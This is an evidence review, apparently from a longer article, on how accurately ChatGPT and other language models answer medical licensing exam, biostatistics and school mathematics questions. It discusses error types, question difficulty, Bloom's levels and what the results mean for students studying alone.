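In Herrmann-Werner and colleagues' study, GPT-4 did worse on questions that students found harder. The paper's difficulty index is the share of students who answered a question correctly, so a higher value means an easier question. With the detailed prompt, the median index was 0.900 for the questions GPT-4 got right and 0.705 for those it got wrong. The abstract is easy to misread because it describes this higher index as a "statistically significant higher difficulty".

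GPT-4 therefore tended to get the same questions wrong as students did, but the overlap was far from complete. With the detailed prompt, about a quarter of its wrong answers were to questions that at least 88% of students had answered correctly, and another quarter were to questions that no more than 38% had answered correctly.

Other exams show the same tendency. Knoedler, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *In-depth analysis of ChatGPT’s performance based on specific signaling words and phrases*, tested GPT-3.5 on 2,377 practice questions for the first part of the American medical licensing exam. Its accuracy fell from 80% on the questions that users of the question bank found easiest to 26% on those they found hardest. Benito, Isla-Jover and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty* that the newer GPT-4o got all 32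 of the easiest questions right but only eight of the 13 hardest. At most a fifth of candidates had answered each of those 13 correctly, so GPT-4o still did far better on them than the average candidate. Even so, students who ask for help only when stuck will tend to ask the chatbot the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

In *Performance of Novel GPT-4 in Otolaryngology Knowledge Assessment*, Revercomb, Patel and colleagues (2024) looked at which options GPT-4 chose as well as how many questions it got right. On 74% of 150 questions about ear, nose and throat medicine, it picked the option that most trainees had picked. The most popular option is usually the right one, so this agreement doesn't show that GPT-4 shares the trainees' misconceptions. A better test would count only the questions that most trainees got wrong.

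### Do models do worse on higher-order questions?

Most studies that use Bloom's taxonomy classify the questions but not the errors. In *Performance of ChatGPT on questions from the Brazilian College of Radiology*, Leitão, Salvador and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 correctly answered 64.4% of 59 lower-order questions and 47.2% of 106 higher-order ones. Yet when they read its 77 wrong answers, they attributed them essentially to a lack of knowledge and found no illogical reasoning.

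The size of this gap is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the printed counts runs from about 2 to 33 percentage points, and a chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.03, not the printed 0.01. The researchers also corrected the chatbot after each mistake, which may have changed its later answers. Their breakdown of the higher-order questions into six types doesn't help explain the gap, because the counts add up to all 165 questions in the test instead of the 106 higher-order ones.

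Results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o vary a lot. The largest study, *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination* (Schubert, Wick and Venkataramani, 2023), found that GPT-4 did about six points worse on higher-order questions. *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* (Souto, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) found smaller gaps on the exams Brazilian doctors take to enter specialist training, and neither was significant (p = 0.09 for GPT-4 and 0.24 for GPT-4o). In Bhayana's two radiology studies, GPT-3.5 had a gap of 24 points and GPT-4 had none on the same 150 questions. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (Almomani, Valaparla and colleagues, 2026) found no drop for GPT-4 or GPT-4o on 107 newly written questions. *Performance evaluation of ChatGPT, GPT-4,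 and Bard on the official board examination* (Toyama, Harigai and colleagues, 2023) found a gap of 34 points for GPT-4 on a Japanese radiology exam.

Tai and Kovarik (2025), in *ChatGPT-4’s Level of Dermatological Knowledge Based on Board Examination Review Questions*, split the questions more finely. GPT-4 got 82% right at the "remember" level, 77% at "apply", 75% at "analyse", 73% at "evaluate" and 25% at "synthesise", an older name for "create". The 25% figure comes from only four questions. The paper's test for any difference between the levels gave p = 0.059. A test for a trend across the levels gives a p-value of about 0.02 with those four questions and 0.08 without them.

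| Study | Model | Questions | Lower-order correct | Higher-order correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leitão and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 165 | 64.4% | 47.2% |
| RSNA | GPT-3.5 | 150 | 84% | 60% |
| RSNA | GPT-4 | 150 | 80% | 81% |
| Schubert and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 1,956 | 71.6% | 62.7% |
| Schubert and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1,956 | 88.5% | 82.0% |
| Toyama and colleagues | GPT-4 | 103 | 79.7% | 45.5% |
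| Tai and Kovarik | GPT-4 | 542 | 81.9% | 75.1% |
| Souto and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1,041 | 83.4% | 79.3% |
| Souto and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,041 | 87.2% | 84.7% |
| Almomani and colleagues | GPT-4 | 107 | 68.0% | 68.4% |
| Almomani and colleagues | GPT-4o | 107 | 80.0% | 82.5% |

Small samples explain some of the disagreement. With about 50 questions in each group, Almomani and colleagues could easily have missed a gap of 10 points. Even with Souto and colleagues' 1,041 questions, the results are consistent with GPT-4 scoring anywhere from about 9 points lower to very slightly higher on higher-order questions.

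The best evidence that the type of question matters comes from Schubert and colleagues. Both models did worse on higher-order questions than on lower-order ones, while human users of their question bank scored about the same on both (73.9% and 73.6%).

Question length could still be responsible. In the same study, the questions that the models got wrong were longer on average, but the questions that the human users got wrong were not. Questions about a patient tend to be both long and higher-order, and the researchers did not separate the two effects. However, Knoedler and colleagues found no correlation between length and GPT-3.5's accuracy, and Revercomb and colleagues found no significant difference in length between the questions GPT-4 got right and wrong. Benito and colleagues' results also count against patient cases being a particular problem, since GPT-4o correctly answered 93% of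 the clinical cases and 87% of the theoretical questions.

All of these comparisons left out questions with images, so images can't explain the gaps in the table. This also makes the table less useful to students who upload photographs. GPT-4 got only 18 of Tai and Kovarik's 53 photo questions right.

Subject matter is another possible cause of the gap between lower-order and higher-order scores. According to Toyama and colleagues, all 15 nuclear medicine questions in the Japanese exam were lower-order, and GPT-4 got 14 of them right. Without them, its lower-order score falls from 80% to 75%, still far above its higher-order score of 45%, so nuclear medicine accounts for only a small part of the gap. In Tai and Kovarik's study, recall questions varied in difficulty. GPT-4 got 87% of them right in material for the first-year exam but 76% in material for the last exam, about the same as its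 overall score on "apply" questions.

Souto and colleagues then gave reasoning models the 92 questions that both GPT-4 and GPT-4o had missed. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 63% of the higher-order questions and 40% of the lower-order ones, and the later o3 solved 60% and 33%. We would expect this pattern if intermediate steps help a model reason but often can't supply a missing fact. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also rerun GPT-4 on these questions, since a second attempt can correct some wrong answers by chance.

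### How far people agree on what is higher-order

All these comparisons depend on someone sorting the questions correctly. Souto and colleagues had one person sort all 1,041, without seeing the models' answers. Tai and Kovarik used two raters, but one was GPT-4, which was also being tested on those questions.

That is risky, because models and experts don't always agree. GPT-4 gave the same label as Schubert and colleagues for 84.5% of 400 sampled questions. But in Almomani and colleagues' study, its agreement with two neurologists was close to chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.09 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for GPT-4o.

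Human raters do better, though not perfectly. In *The retention benefits of cumulative versus non-cumulative midterms in introductory biology*, two raters agreed on 86% of exam questions, with a kappa of 0.71. In *Prompting the Question* (Lopiano, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), two raters agreed on 98% of 510 anatomy questions that ChatGPT wrote, but the research team had discussed the criteria in detail beforehand.

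Putting questions in the wrong group tends to make a real gap look smaller. Suppose a model scores 85% on lower-order questions and 75% on higher-order ones, and 15% of the questions in each group belong in the other. The model would then appear to score 83.5% and 76.5%, an apparent gap of 7 points instead of 10. Some of the small gaps in the table may therefore be underestimates.

Questions at the "apply" level are the hardest to classify. The biology raters eventually counted them as higher-order only if they took at least two steps of reasoning, not including searching for information in a long question. Lopiano and colleagues counted a question as higher-order only if students had to apply clinical knowledge to a patient's case. A two-step calculation that didn't involve a patient would be higher-order under the biology rule but lower-order under theirs.

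## Ten biostatistics problems and the hints needed to solve them

Exercises in biostatistics, the use of statistics in medicine and public health, usually require a student to pick a method, recall its formula and get every intermediate number right, so one early mistake can make the final answer wrong. Ignjatović and Stevanović (2023), in *Efficacy and limitations of ChatGPT as a biostatistical problem-solving tool*, gave ten such exercises to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They drew the problems at random from the *Oxford Handbook of Medical Statistics*, rewrote tables as text and marked each answer as right or wrong. When a model answered incorrectly, they gave it more details and asked again.

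GPT-3.5 solved five problems at the first attempt, and GPT-4 solved six. Within three attempts, the totals rose to seven and ten. GPT-4 relied heavily on the researchers' hints to reach ten, so even a patient student might not have got all ten problems solved without them.

| Problem | GPT-3.5 solved it at | GPT-4 solved it at | Help given to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical data | First attempt | First attempt | None |
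| Cross-sectional study | First attempt | First attempt | None |
| Measuring reliability | First attempt | First attempt | None |
| Properties of probability | First attempt | First attempt | None |
| Paired t-test | First attempt | First attempt | None |
| 95% confidence interval | Third attempt | First attempt | None |
| Binomial distribution | Third attempt | Second attempt | The final answer |
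| Chi-square test | Not solved | Second attempt | The expected frequencies |
| One-way analysis of variance | Not solved | Third attempt | Corrections to the overall mean and the variation within groups |
| Sample size | Not solved | Third attempt | The final answer, then the formula |

GPT-3.5's errors were mostly basic. For the confidence interval, it twice miscalculated the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. In the analysis of variance, it got the means of two of the three groups wrong, and on the next attempt it used a wrong formula for the variation within groups. It still couldn't solve the problem after the researchers told it the answer.

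GPT-3.5 made a different error each time it attempted the chi-square test, which checks whether two characteristics, such as treatment and recovery, are related. It first set up the contingency table (the counts of patients in each combination) incorrectly, then failed to add up the total number of patients, and finally miscalculated the test value.

### Hints that contain part of the answer

GPT-4 solved four problems after a failed first attempt, each time with a hint that contained information from the solution. In the chi-square problem, it built the contingency table correctly but got the expected frequencies wrong, which are the counts we would expect if the two characteristics were unrelated. If 50 of 100 patients took a drug and 40 of the 100 recovered, we would expect 50 × 40 / 100 = 20 patients to have taken the drug and recovered. Once the researchers supplied the correct frequencies,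 GPT-4 only had to subtract, square, divide and add.

GPT-4 found the right formula for the binomial problem, which asks for the probability of a certain number of successes in a series of trials, only after the researchers gave it the final answer. For the sample size problem, they had to give it the formula as well.

A student at home doesn't have this information and may not know that a second attempt is necessary. ChatGPT never declined to answer for lack of knowledge, and it defended wrong results before eventually accepting a hint. Its willingness to accept hints is not very reassuring either, because the researchers report giving only correct ones. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so ChatGPT might have accepted wrong hints too.

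First-attempt accuracy is therefore the better guide to what a student can expect, but ten problems give only a rough estimate of it. GPT-3.5 solved five of the ten on the first attempt, and GPT-4 solved six. Using Wilson's method, which suits small samples, the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 76% for GPT-3.5 and about 31% to 83% for GPT-4. The models differed on only one problem, so these first-attempt results can't show which was better.

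Ignjatović and Stevanović called both first-attempt scores "below average" because they usually grade seven out of ten as average. No students took the same test, so the label doesn't mean the chatbots did worse than a typical student.

Researchers still count answers given after a correction. In *Accuracy and Teachability of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Solving Pharmaceutical Calculations*, Kumar and Bharathi (2026) gave five unnamed free chatbots 35 questions on drug doses, infusion rates and dilutions. The chatbots got between 69% and 89% right. The researchers then gave each chatbot the correct solution to every question it had missed and retested it on the same or similar questions. In total, the chatbots got 38 of 41 right on the retest, which Kumar and Bharathi call high "teachability".

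If the second question was the same as the first, the chatbot could have copied the solution. A correction also normally lasts only for that conversation, so the next student to ask may get the original error. The paper is also a weak source because its text and main table give different scores for adult and children's doses. Still, a first-attempt error rate between 11% and 31% would be worrying for anyone learning to calculate doses.

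Chatbots may be particularly weak at calculations in pharmacy. In *Evaluating the Accuracy and Educational Potential of Generative AI Models*, GPT-4o answered 97.5% of questions about drug treatment correctly but only 67.5% of those that required pharmaceutical calculations. Google's Gemini 2.5 got 70% of the calculations right.

### How one slip reverses a conclusion

Ignjatović and Stevanović noticed frequent errors in problems with many operations. We would expect this even from a model that rarely makes a mistake on any one step. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time.

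Analysis of variance shows how much damage a single slip can do. The method tests whether the means of several groups differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose that three small groups of patients have these scores on a pain scale:

- **Group A:** 2, 4, 6
- **Group B:** 5, 7, 9
- **Group C:** 8, 10, 12

The group means are 4, 7 and 10, and the overall mean is 7. To measure the variation between groups, we square each group mean's distance from the overall mean, multiply by the number of patients in the group (three) and add the results, which gives 3 × (9 + 0 + 9) = 54. To measure the variation within groups, we square each patient's distance from their own group's mean and add the results. Each group contributes 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, so the total is 24.

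We then divide the first total by 2 (the number of groups minus one) and the second by 6 (the number of patients minus the number of groups). The ratio of the results, F, is 27 / 4 = 6.75. If the groups really had the same mean, F would exceed 5.14 only 5% of the time, so the difference is statistically significant.

Now suppose that a chatbot miscalculates the first mean as 5, much as GPT-3.5 miscalculated two group means, and does everything else correctly:

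| | Correct | First mean taken as 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 7 | 7.33 |
| Variation between groups | 54 | 38 |
| Variation within groups | 24 | 27 |
| F | 6.75 | 4.22 |
| p-value | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| Significant at the 5% level? | Yes | No |

The slip makes the group means look closer together and the values within groups look more spread out, and both changes lower F. A student who copies this solution will report that the study found no significant difference. If the chatbot had made the first mean 3, F would have been 8.22. The conclusion would then be right despite the wrong numbers, and a teacher who checked only the conclusion would miss the error.

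A simple check is that the differences between the scores and their own group's mean must add up to zero. With a mean of 5, the differences in group A are −3, −1 and 1, which add up to −3. The check takes a few seconds, but only a student who knows how the method works will think of it.

### From arithmetic to the choice of test

Arithmetic has since become less of a problem. Ignjatović, Anđelković-Apostolović and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT's progress over time*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 one correlation exercise from another textbook in October 2023, March 2024 and July 2024, and checked 12 values in the solution. Both models improved significantly, and GPT-4 reached full accuracy by March 2024.

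GPT-4's accuracy may have slipped a little between March and July. If it was perfect in both months, comparing each with October should give the same p-value, but Ignjatović and colleagues report 0.004 for March and 0.026 for July. A single correlation exercise can't show whether GPT-4 had improved at analysis of variance or sample sizes, the two topics that had given it the most trouble.

ChatGPT probably improved partly because it became able to write and run Python code. Without code, a language model has to predict the digits of a result instead of calculating them. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4.0's data analytic proficiency in epidemiological studies* found that GPT-4 matched standard statistical software on averages, group comparisons and correlations, but was less reliable with advanced methods.

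But code does not help a chatbot choose the right calculation. In *ChatGPT for Univariate Statistics*, Ruta, Gaidici and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the records of 2,740 hospital patients and let it analyse them in Python. It calculated means, medians and measures of spread correctly in every trial. The researchers then asked it eight questions that each required a different statistical test, such as whether the length of hospital stay differed between racial groups. They asked each question ten times at three levels of detail and counted a result as correct if both the test statistic and the p-value were within 1% of the expected value.

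| Prompt | What it contained | Expected test chosen | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The research question, the variables and the tasks to perform | 47.5% | 32.5% |
| Intermediate | The same, plus how to clean the data and check the test's assumptions | 85.0% | 81.3% |
| Advanced | The same as intermediate, plus a suggested test | 92.5% | 92.5% |

The analysis of variance problem shows the same pattern. GPT-4 solved it in one of ten trials with the basic prompt, seven with the intermediate prompt and eight with the advanced one. Choosing the wrong test accounted for 51 of the 77 errors across all the trials.

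The basic score is probably too harsh. In all ten basic trials of the chi-square test, GPT-4 chose the right test, but the Python function it used applied a correction meant for small samples. With 2,740 patients, this correction would hardly have changed the conclusion. Counting those trials as correct would raise the basic score from 32.5% to 45%. The researchers also marked a trial wrong if GPT-4 asked for more information, although a good tutor would often ask too. Some of the tests marked wrong may also have been defensible, because hospital charges and lengths of stay are often very unevenly distributed, and statisticians can disagree about the best test for such data.

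Even so, the gap between basic and advanced prompts is too large for these quibbles to explain. A student who can name the right statistical test in the prompt has already done the part of the problem that requires judgement. More detailed prompts, like the hints in the 2023 study, therefore require knowledge that the student may be using the chatbot to acquire.

How much this matters depends on the assignment. A textbook exercise that says "carry out a one-way analysis of variance" already names the test, so a student who copies it into a chatbot includes that part of an advanced prompt. A student with a data set and a research question for a thesis is more likely to write something like the basic prompt. *ChatGPT's Skills in Statistical Analysis Using the Example of Allergology* reached a similar conclusion in 2023. ChatGPT answered only half of 40 statistics questions correctly, and the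 paper attributed the errors to questions that omitted details such as the sample size and the type of variable.

Including every necessary detail in the prompt does not guarantee a correct answer, though. Dobler, Binder and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians*, asked GPT-4o how many patients a trial of a new cancer treatment would need. Their prompt gave the expected survival times, the follow-up time, the dropout rate and every other figure required. The correct answer was 334. In ten separate chats, GPT-4o's answers ranged from 78 to 665, with a median of 84.

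Nine of the ten answers were too low for the same reason. The standard formula for the number of deaths such a trial must observe is

deaths = 7.85 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × (ln HR)²)

Here 7.85 reflects the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of patients in each group, and HR is the hazard ratio, which compares the groups' risks of dying at any given time. With equal groups, *p*₁ × *p*₂ is 0.25. GPT-4o left this term out, so its answer was about a quarter of the correct number, 48 deaths instead of 191. A trial planned for 48 deaths would have roughly a 29% chance of detecting the difference instead of 80%.

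Dobler and colleagues advise running several chats to see whether the answers agree, but on this problem repeated chats would have given about 84. The answers came close to 334 only after the researchers asked GPT-4o to check whether it had accounted for the group shares. They could ask this because they had read the code and knew what was missing.

The newer reasoning models did somewhat better without such a hint. In three chats each, o3's answers were 84, 84 and 333, and o4-mini's were 334, 334 and 81. Three chats are too few to rank the models, but they show that the error had not disappeared.

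### Errors that students notice and errors they don't

In these tests the chatbot worked alone, but a person using it can question its output. A 2024 randomised trial at the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute gives some idea of how much that helps. Postgraduate students and academic staff had 45 minutes to analyse a simulated data set (Dhokotera, Joubert and colleagues, 2025, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Data Analysis*). One group worked entirely in ChatGPT, while the other used standard statistical software and could ask ChatGPT for help.

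The ChatGPT-only group averaged 9.4 points out of 17 and the software group 8.5. With 30 participants, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55). The ChatGPT-only group finished faster, in 38 minutes on average compared with 45, and produced better graphs. However, only one of its 15 members completed the analysis without a serious mistake, compared with four of 15 in the software group. The researchers defined a serious mistake as one that led to wrong results. This difference could also be due to chance.

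Of the 30 participants, 25 made a serious mistake, although all had taken courses in statistics and epidemiology or had equivalent experience. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused or prevented mistakes, because both groups had access to it. The researchers had planned a third group without ChatGPT but dropped it when too few people signed up.

One of the mistakes involved logistic regression, a method for estimating how a factor such as smoking affects the odds of a disease. The software calculates a coefficient, which the analyst has to convert into an odds ratio by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to that power. According to one participant, ChatGPT presented the unconverted coefficient for smoking as an odds ratio.

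Suppose the coefficient is 0.7. The odds ratio is then about 2.0, so smoking roughly doubles the odds of disease. If 0.7 were itself the odds ratio, smoking would lower the odds by 30%. The participant caught the error because ChatGPT wrote that smoking raised the risk but gave a number below 1. If ChatGPT had written that smoking lowered the risk, the text would have matched the number, and only someone who expected smoking to be harmful would have had reason to suspect an error.

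In other cases, ChatGPT converted the coefficient but not its confidence interval. Given a coefficient of 0.7 and an interval from 0.3 to 1.1, it would report an odds ratio of 2.0 with the same interval. An estimate cannot lie outside its confidence interval, so an attentive student can spot this error without knowing anything about the disease.

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) centers its analysis on this distinction between noticeable and hidden errors. Seventy students in an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich took a mock exam, and GPT-4 wrote feedback on each answer. Unlike the chatbots in the other studies, GPT-4 had the teachers' solutions from the start. The researchers read all 2,389 pieces of feedback and found at least one error in 167 (7%).

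This averages more than two faulty pieces of feedback per student in a single exam. Errors affected about 11% of the feedback on wrong answers but less than 3% of the feedback on correct ones, so the students who most needed an explanation were the most likely to get a faulty one. However, the researchers counted anything that might confuse a beginner as an error, including single mistranslated words.

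In ten cases, GPT-4 rejected a correct answer because the student and the solution gave the same amount, one in euros and the other in cents. In another exercise, it added birds and fish to a question about cats and dogs. Such errors are annoying, but Herklotz and colleagues expect most students to recognise them. A student who is already unsure might still give up a correct answer.

The hidden errors were wrong ideas explained plausibly. Six pieces of feedback implied that Spearman's correlation works only for continuous measurements, although it also suits ranked data such as school grades. Others confused ordered categories with unordered ones. A beginner is unlikely to notice these errors and could later choose the wrong test because of them.

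One common error looks hidden but isn't entirely. The exercise asked students to predict a household's holiday spending from its income and whether it had children, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In 30 cases, GPT-4 treated the variable as the number of children. One piece of feedback multiplied the effect of children by two and printed this calculation:

259.02195 + 0.27891 × 2,700 − 66.71902 × 2 = 945.3599

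The left side equals about 878.64. The printed result is what the formula gives for the correct value of 1, so GPT-4 probably took it from the teachers' solution and attached it to its own wrong working. A student who compares only the final result with the solution will find that they match, but entering the calculation into a calculator will show that something is wrong, though not necessarily what.

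Herklotz and colleagues judged which errors students would notice but did not test this. Other researchers have planted errors in a chatbot's answers and found that learners often miss them. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of the Munich students rated the feedback as useful, but this is weak evidence that they noticed errors, because a student who had accepted an error without noticing it would have no reason to rate the feedback lower.

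### Statistics questions put to newer models

More recent models do well on textbook statistics. The latest version of the *StatEval* benchmark (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,000 problems from undergraduate and graduate courses. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 91%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 about 87%. These scores include partial credit for unfinished or partly wrong solutions, which were marked by another language model, GPT-5.4-mini.

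In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) report much lower scores. They gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams, and the models got between 55% and 78% right. GPT-5.4 scored 74%. The scores are lower partly because 24 questions required the model to interpret an image, and a few others could not be worked out because they depended on the result of an earlier question that the models had not seen. McGee and colleagues also reviewed the questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two mistakes in the answer key of the high school exam.

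The most useful finding for students is that models differ in what they do when they can't solve a question. Grok 4.3 had the highest score, with 57 right answers, but it answered every question, so the other 16 were wrong. GPT-5 got 49 right but only seven wrong. On 14 questions it said that it could not reach a conclusion, usually a sign that an image or an earlier result was missing, and on three it gave no response.

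McGee and colleagues counted every unanswered question as wrong, which put GPT-5 well behind. But when GPT-5 did answer, it was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 78% for Grok 4.3. GPT-5 would have misled a student with no answer key less than half as often as Grok 4.3, and the student would have known which questions to take to a teacher.

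## School mathematics examinations and the student who studies alone

School mathematics questions usually have one right answer, so researchers can measure a chatbot's accuracy quickly and with little dispute over marking. In 2023, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT questions from past Taiwanese examinations for middle school students. It answered about 90% correctly overall and more than 80% in each of the six areas of mathematics that Taiwanese schools teach. Their paper, *Solving the Self-regulated Learning Problem*, converts these figures into grades of A+ and A. It concludes that ChatGPT is an excellent learning tool that can improve students' self-regulation.

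A chatbot that gets 90% of problems right earns an A+, but on a homework sheet of 20 problems it would still get two wrong on average. If its errors are independent, it has only a 12% chance of getting the whole sheet right, and a student working at home cannot tell which answers to distrust.

### From correct answers to self-regulation

Many students in flipped classrooms struggle to manage their work at home, and Li and colleagues start from this problem. For a correct answer to lead to better self-regulation, the student has to notice that something is unclear, ask about that point, and use the reply to correct their own work instead of copying it. An accuracy test involves none of these steps, because the researchers type in the questions themselves. The paper's abstract reports no data on students.

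High accuracy could have the opposite effect, because a student who finds that the chatbot is nearly always right has little reason to keep checking it, or to check their own work in any other way. To support the claim, researchers would have to compare how students plan, monitor and reflect (the activities in Zimmerman's model) with and without a chatbot.

A small Finnish study comes closer because it looked at what students typed. *Students' Use of ChatGPT in an Algebra Class* (Braskén, Berts and colleagues, 2025) followed an upper-secondary algebra course for 15 weeks. Fourteen of the 15 students finished the course. Students could use the free version of ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked, and they agreed to share their conversations. In three short sessions, the teacher had them try it and showed them ways to learn with it besides asking for solutions.

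The researchers counted everything a student typed about one problem as one prompt. The students shared 121 prompts, 75 from the teacher's sessions and 46 spontaneous. The researchers rated the spontaneous prompts on four criteria: how far the student depended on ChatGPT for the answer, and whether they explored the mathematics, sought feedback, and set goals or reflected. About half were of low quality, and only two received the highest rating.

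In a typical low-rated prompt, the student pasted in a fraction to simplify and asked nothing else. One of the better prompts concerned a number that equals the inverse of its square. The student asked what an inverse number was, and then whether the inverse of *x* was therefore 1/*x*. This student was testing their own understanding, and still had to set up and solve the equation *x* = 1/*x*².

The researchers found only one mathematical error in ChatGPT's replies to all 121 prompts, so accuracy was not the obstacle. But few of the spontaneous prompts showed goal-setting or reflection. Spontaneous use rose for a week or two after one of the teacher's sessions and then fell back, while the quality of the prompts stayed the same throughout.

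The study is too small to show how common such habits are. Three students wrote 35 of the 46 spontaneous prompts, so the ratings mostly describe those three. The prompts also don't record what students did on paper. In the final questionnaire, six of 13 students said they had used ChatGPT to check their own calculations for errors, which is a form of monitoring. Without a comparison group, Braskén and colleagues cannot show whether ChatGPT improved or worsened self-regulation. Their results do show that a class can have a very accurate chatbot and some instruction in using it, and still mostly ask it for answers.

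### A Vietnamese examination with a different verdict

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of ChatGPT in Mathematical Reasoning and Problem Solving*, Dao and Le (2023) tested ChatGPT on 250 four-option multiple-choice questions from Vietnam's national high school graduation examinations from 2019 to 2023. ChatGPT answered 147 correctly (59%) and scored below most Vietnamese students in every year.

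The questions fall into four levels based on Bloom's taxonomy. "Knowledge" and "comprehension" correspond roughly to remembering and understanding. "Application" means using a concept in a similar or unfamiliar situation, and "high application" means using it on an entirely new problem.

| Level | Questions | Correct | Correct, leaving out derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 103 | 85 (83%) | 73 of 79 (92%) |
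| Comprehension | 77 | 48 (62%) | 42 of 62 (68%) |
| Application | 41 | 11 (27%) | 11 of 35 (31%) |
| High application | 29 | 3 (10%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

ChatGPT got 14 of the 70 questions on the two upper levels right, or 20%, while blind guessing would average 25%. One possible reason is that examiners often base wrong options on common mistakes, so a model that makes those mistakes can do worse than a guesser. Luck could also explain ChatGPT's 10% score at the top level, since a guesser would get three or fewer of the 29 questions right about 5% of the time.

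Dao and Le partly blame graphs, which ChatGPT could not read at the time. Many questions on derivatives required a graph or a table of a function's behaviour, and ChatGPT got only 20 of those 57 questions right. The last column of the table excludes the whole topic. Without it, the scores at the three lower levels rise, but the fall from the lowest level to the highest becomes steeper. Some questions in other topics, such as solid geometry, may also have needed a figure, but missing graphs are unlikely to be the main cause of the fall.

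The required answer format probably hurt ChatGPT's performance more. Dao and Le told it to give its choice first and its explanation second, so it had to pick a letter before writing any of the working. This hardly matters for their sample question, the volume of a cube with edge 2*a*, but on a six-step problem it forces the model to guess and then justify the guess. A student who asks for a worked solution gets the steps first, so the test may have understated how accurate the answers students got would have been, even in 2023.

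The examination also runs from easy questions to hard ones, so the results can't separate the effect of level from that of difficulty.

These details explain much of why ChatGPT earned an A+ on one examination and a mediocre mark on the other. The Taiwanese questions were for younger students, and an overall percentage mostly reflects how many hard questions the examiners included. On an examination with four knowledge questions for every comprehension question and none on derivatives, ChatGPT would have scored about 87% at the rates in the table, close to its 90% in Taiwan.

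### Marking each step

To find out where solutions go wrong, Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, divided solutions into steps and gave each step one of four codes:

- **Conditionally correct:** the step is right, given whatever came before it.
- **Procedural error:** the step contains a slip in copying, arithmetic or algebra, but the idea behind it is sound.
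- **Conceptual error:** the step misunderstands the problem or misuses a mathematical idea.
- **Impasse error:** the solver cannot get any further.

One of their problem types asks for two numbers with a given sum and product. Here is an invented solution for a sum of 50 and a product of 621:

| Step | Working | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numbers *x* and 50 − *x*, so *x*(50 − *x*) = 621 | Conditionally correct |
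| 2 | Rearrange to *x*² − 50*x* + 621 = 0 | Conditionally correct |
| 3 | 50² − 4 × 621 = 2,500 − 2,464 = 36 | Procedural error |
| 4 | *x* = (50 ± 6) / 2, so the numbers are 28 and 22 | Conditionally correct |

Four times 621 is 2,484, so step 3 should give 16, and the numbers are 27 and 23. A marker using only an answer key would give this solution no marks, although three of its four steps are sound and a student could learn the method from it. Writing the second number as 50 + *x* in step 1 would be a conceptual error, and a student who copied it would learn something false. The slip is still harmful to a student who has found 27 and 23 and wants confirmation, but the student can catch it by multiplying the solution's two numbers, because 28 × 22 is 616, not 621.

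Zhang and Graf deliberately chose problems that language models find hard. They generated ten of each type and ran each model three times, so the scores below are out of 30. The third type asks for whole numbers that satisfy an equation such as 2*x*² = 3*y*³. (One solution is *x* = 18 and *y* = 6, which makes both sides 648.)

| Problem type | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
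| Multiply two five-digit numbers | 2 | 28 | 4 | 30 |
| Find two numbers from their sum and product | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Find whole-number solutions to an equation | 8 | 21 | 20 | 25 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o1 are both reasoning models, but only o1 clearly beat the non-reasoning model from the same company. Zhang and Graf thought DeepSeek-R1 went over its intermediate steps so much that it neglected essential parts of the solution.

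Procedural errors were the most common. In the multiplications, the models often went wrong in the last step, adding the partial products, which a student can catch with a calculator. Conceptual errors were rarer and appeared mainly in the whole-number equations, where a student is least likely to recognise them, but the student can still check a solution by substituting the numbers into the equation.

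One weakness of the coding is that the model o1 assigned the codes, and a human expert checked only 70 of its steps, all from multiplication problems. In the whole-number equations, o1 got five of 30 answers wrong, yet the coding showed no clear error in its solutions. Zhang and Graf suggest that subtle numerical inaccuracies caused this. A simpler explanation is that o1 failed to detect its own mistakes when it coded its solutions.

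### Finding the mistake in a student's work

A student working alone often wants to find the error in a solution they already know is wrong. A chatbot that can solve the problem may still fail to find the error, because the two abilities are only loosely connected.

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek*, gave six models incorrect step-by-step solutions and asked for the first wrong step. On 1,002 primary school word problems, GPT-4o found that step 54% of the time when given only the problem and the incorrect solution, and 64% of the time when also given a correct solution. On a harder set of problems, the correct solution raised its accuracy from 39% to 44%. The title exaggerates a little, since GPT-4o did much better than random guessing, which would find the step 18% of the time on the easier set and 10% on the harder one. But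 even with a correct solution, it missed the step in more than a third of the easier problems, which is too often for a tutor.

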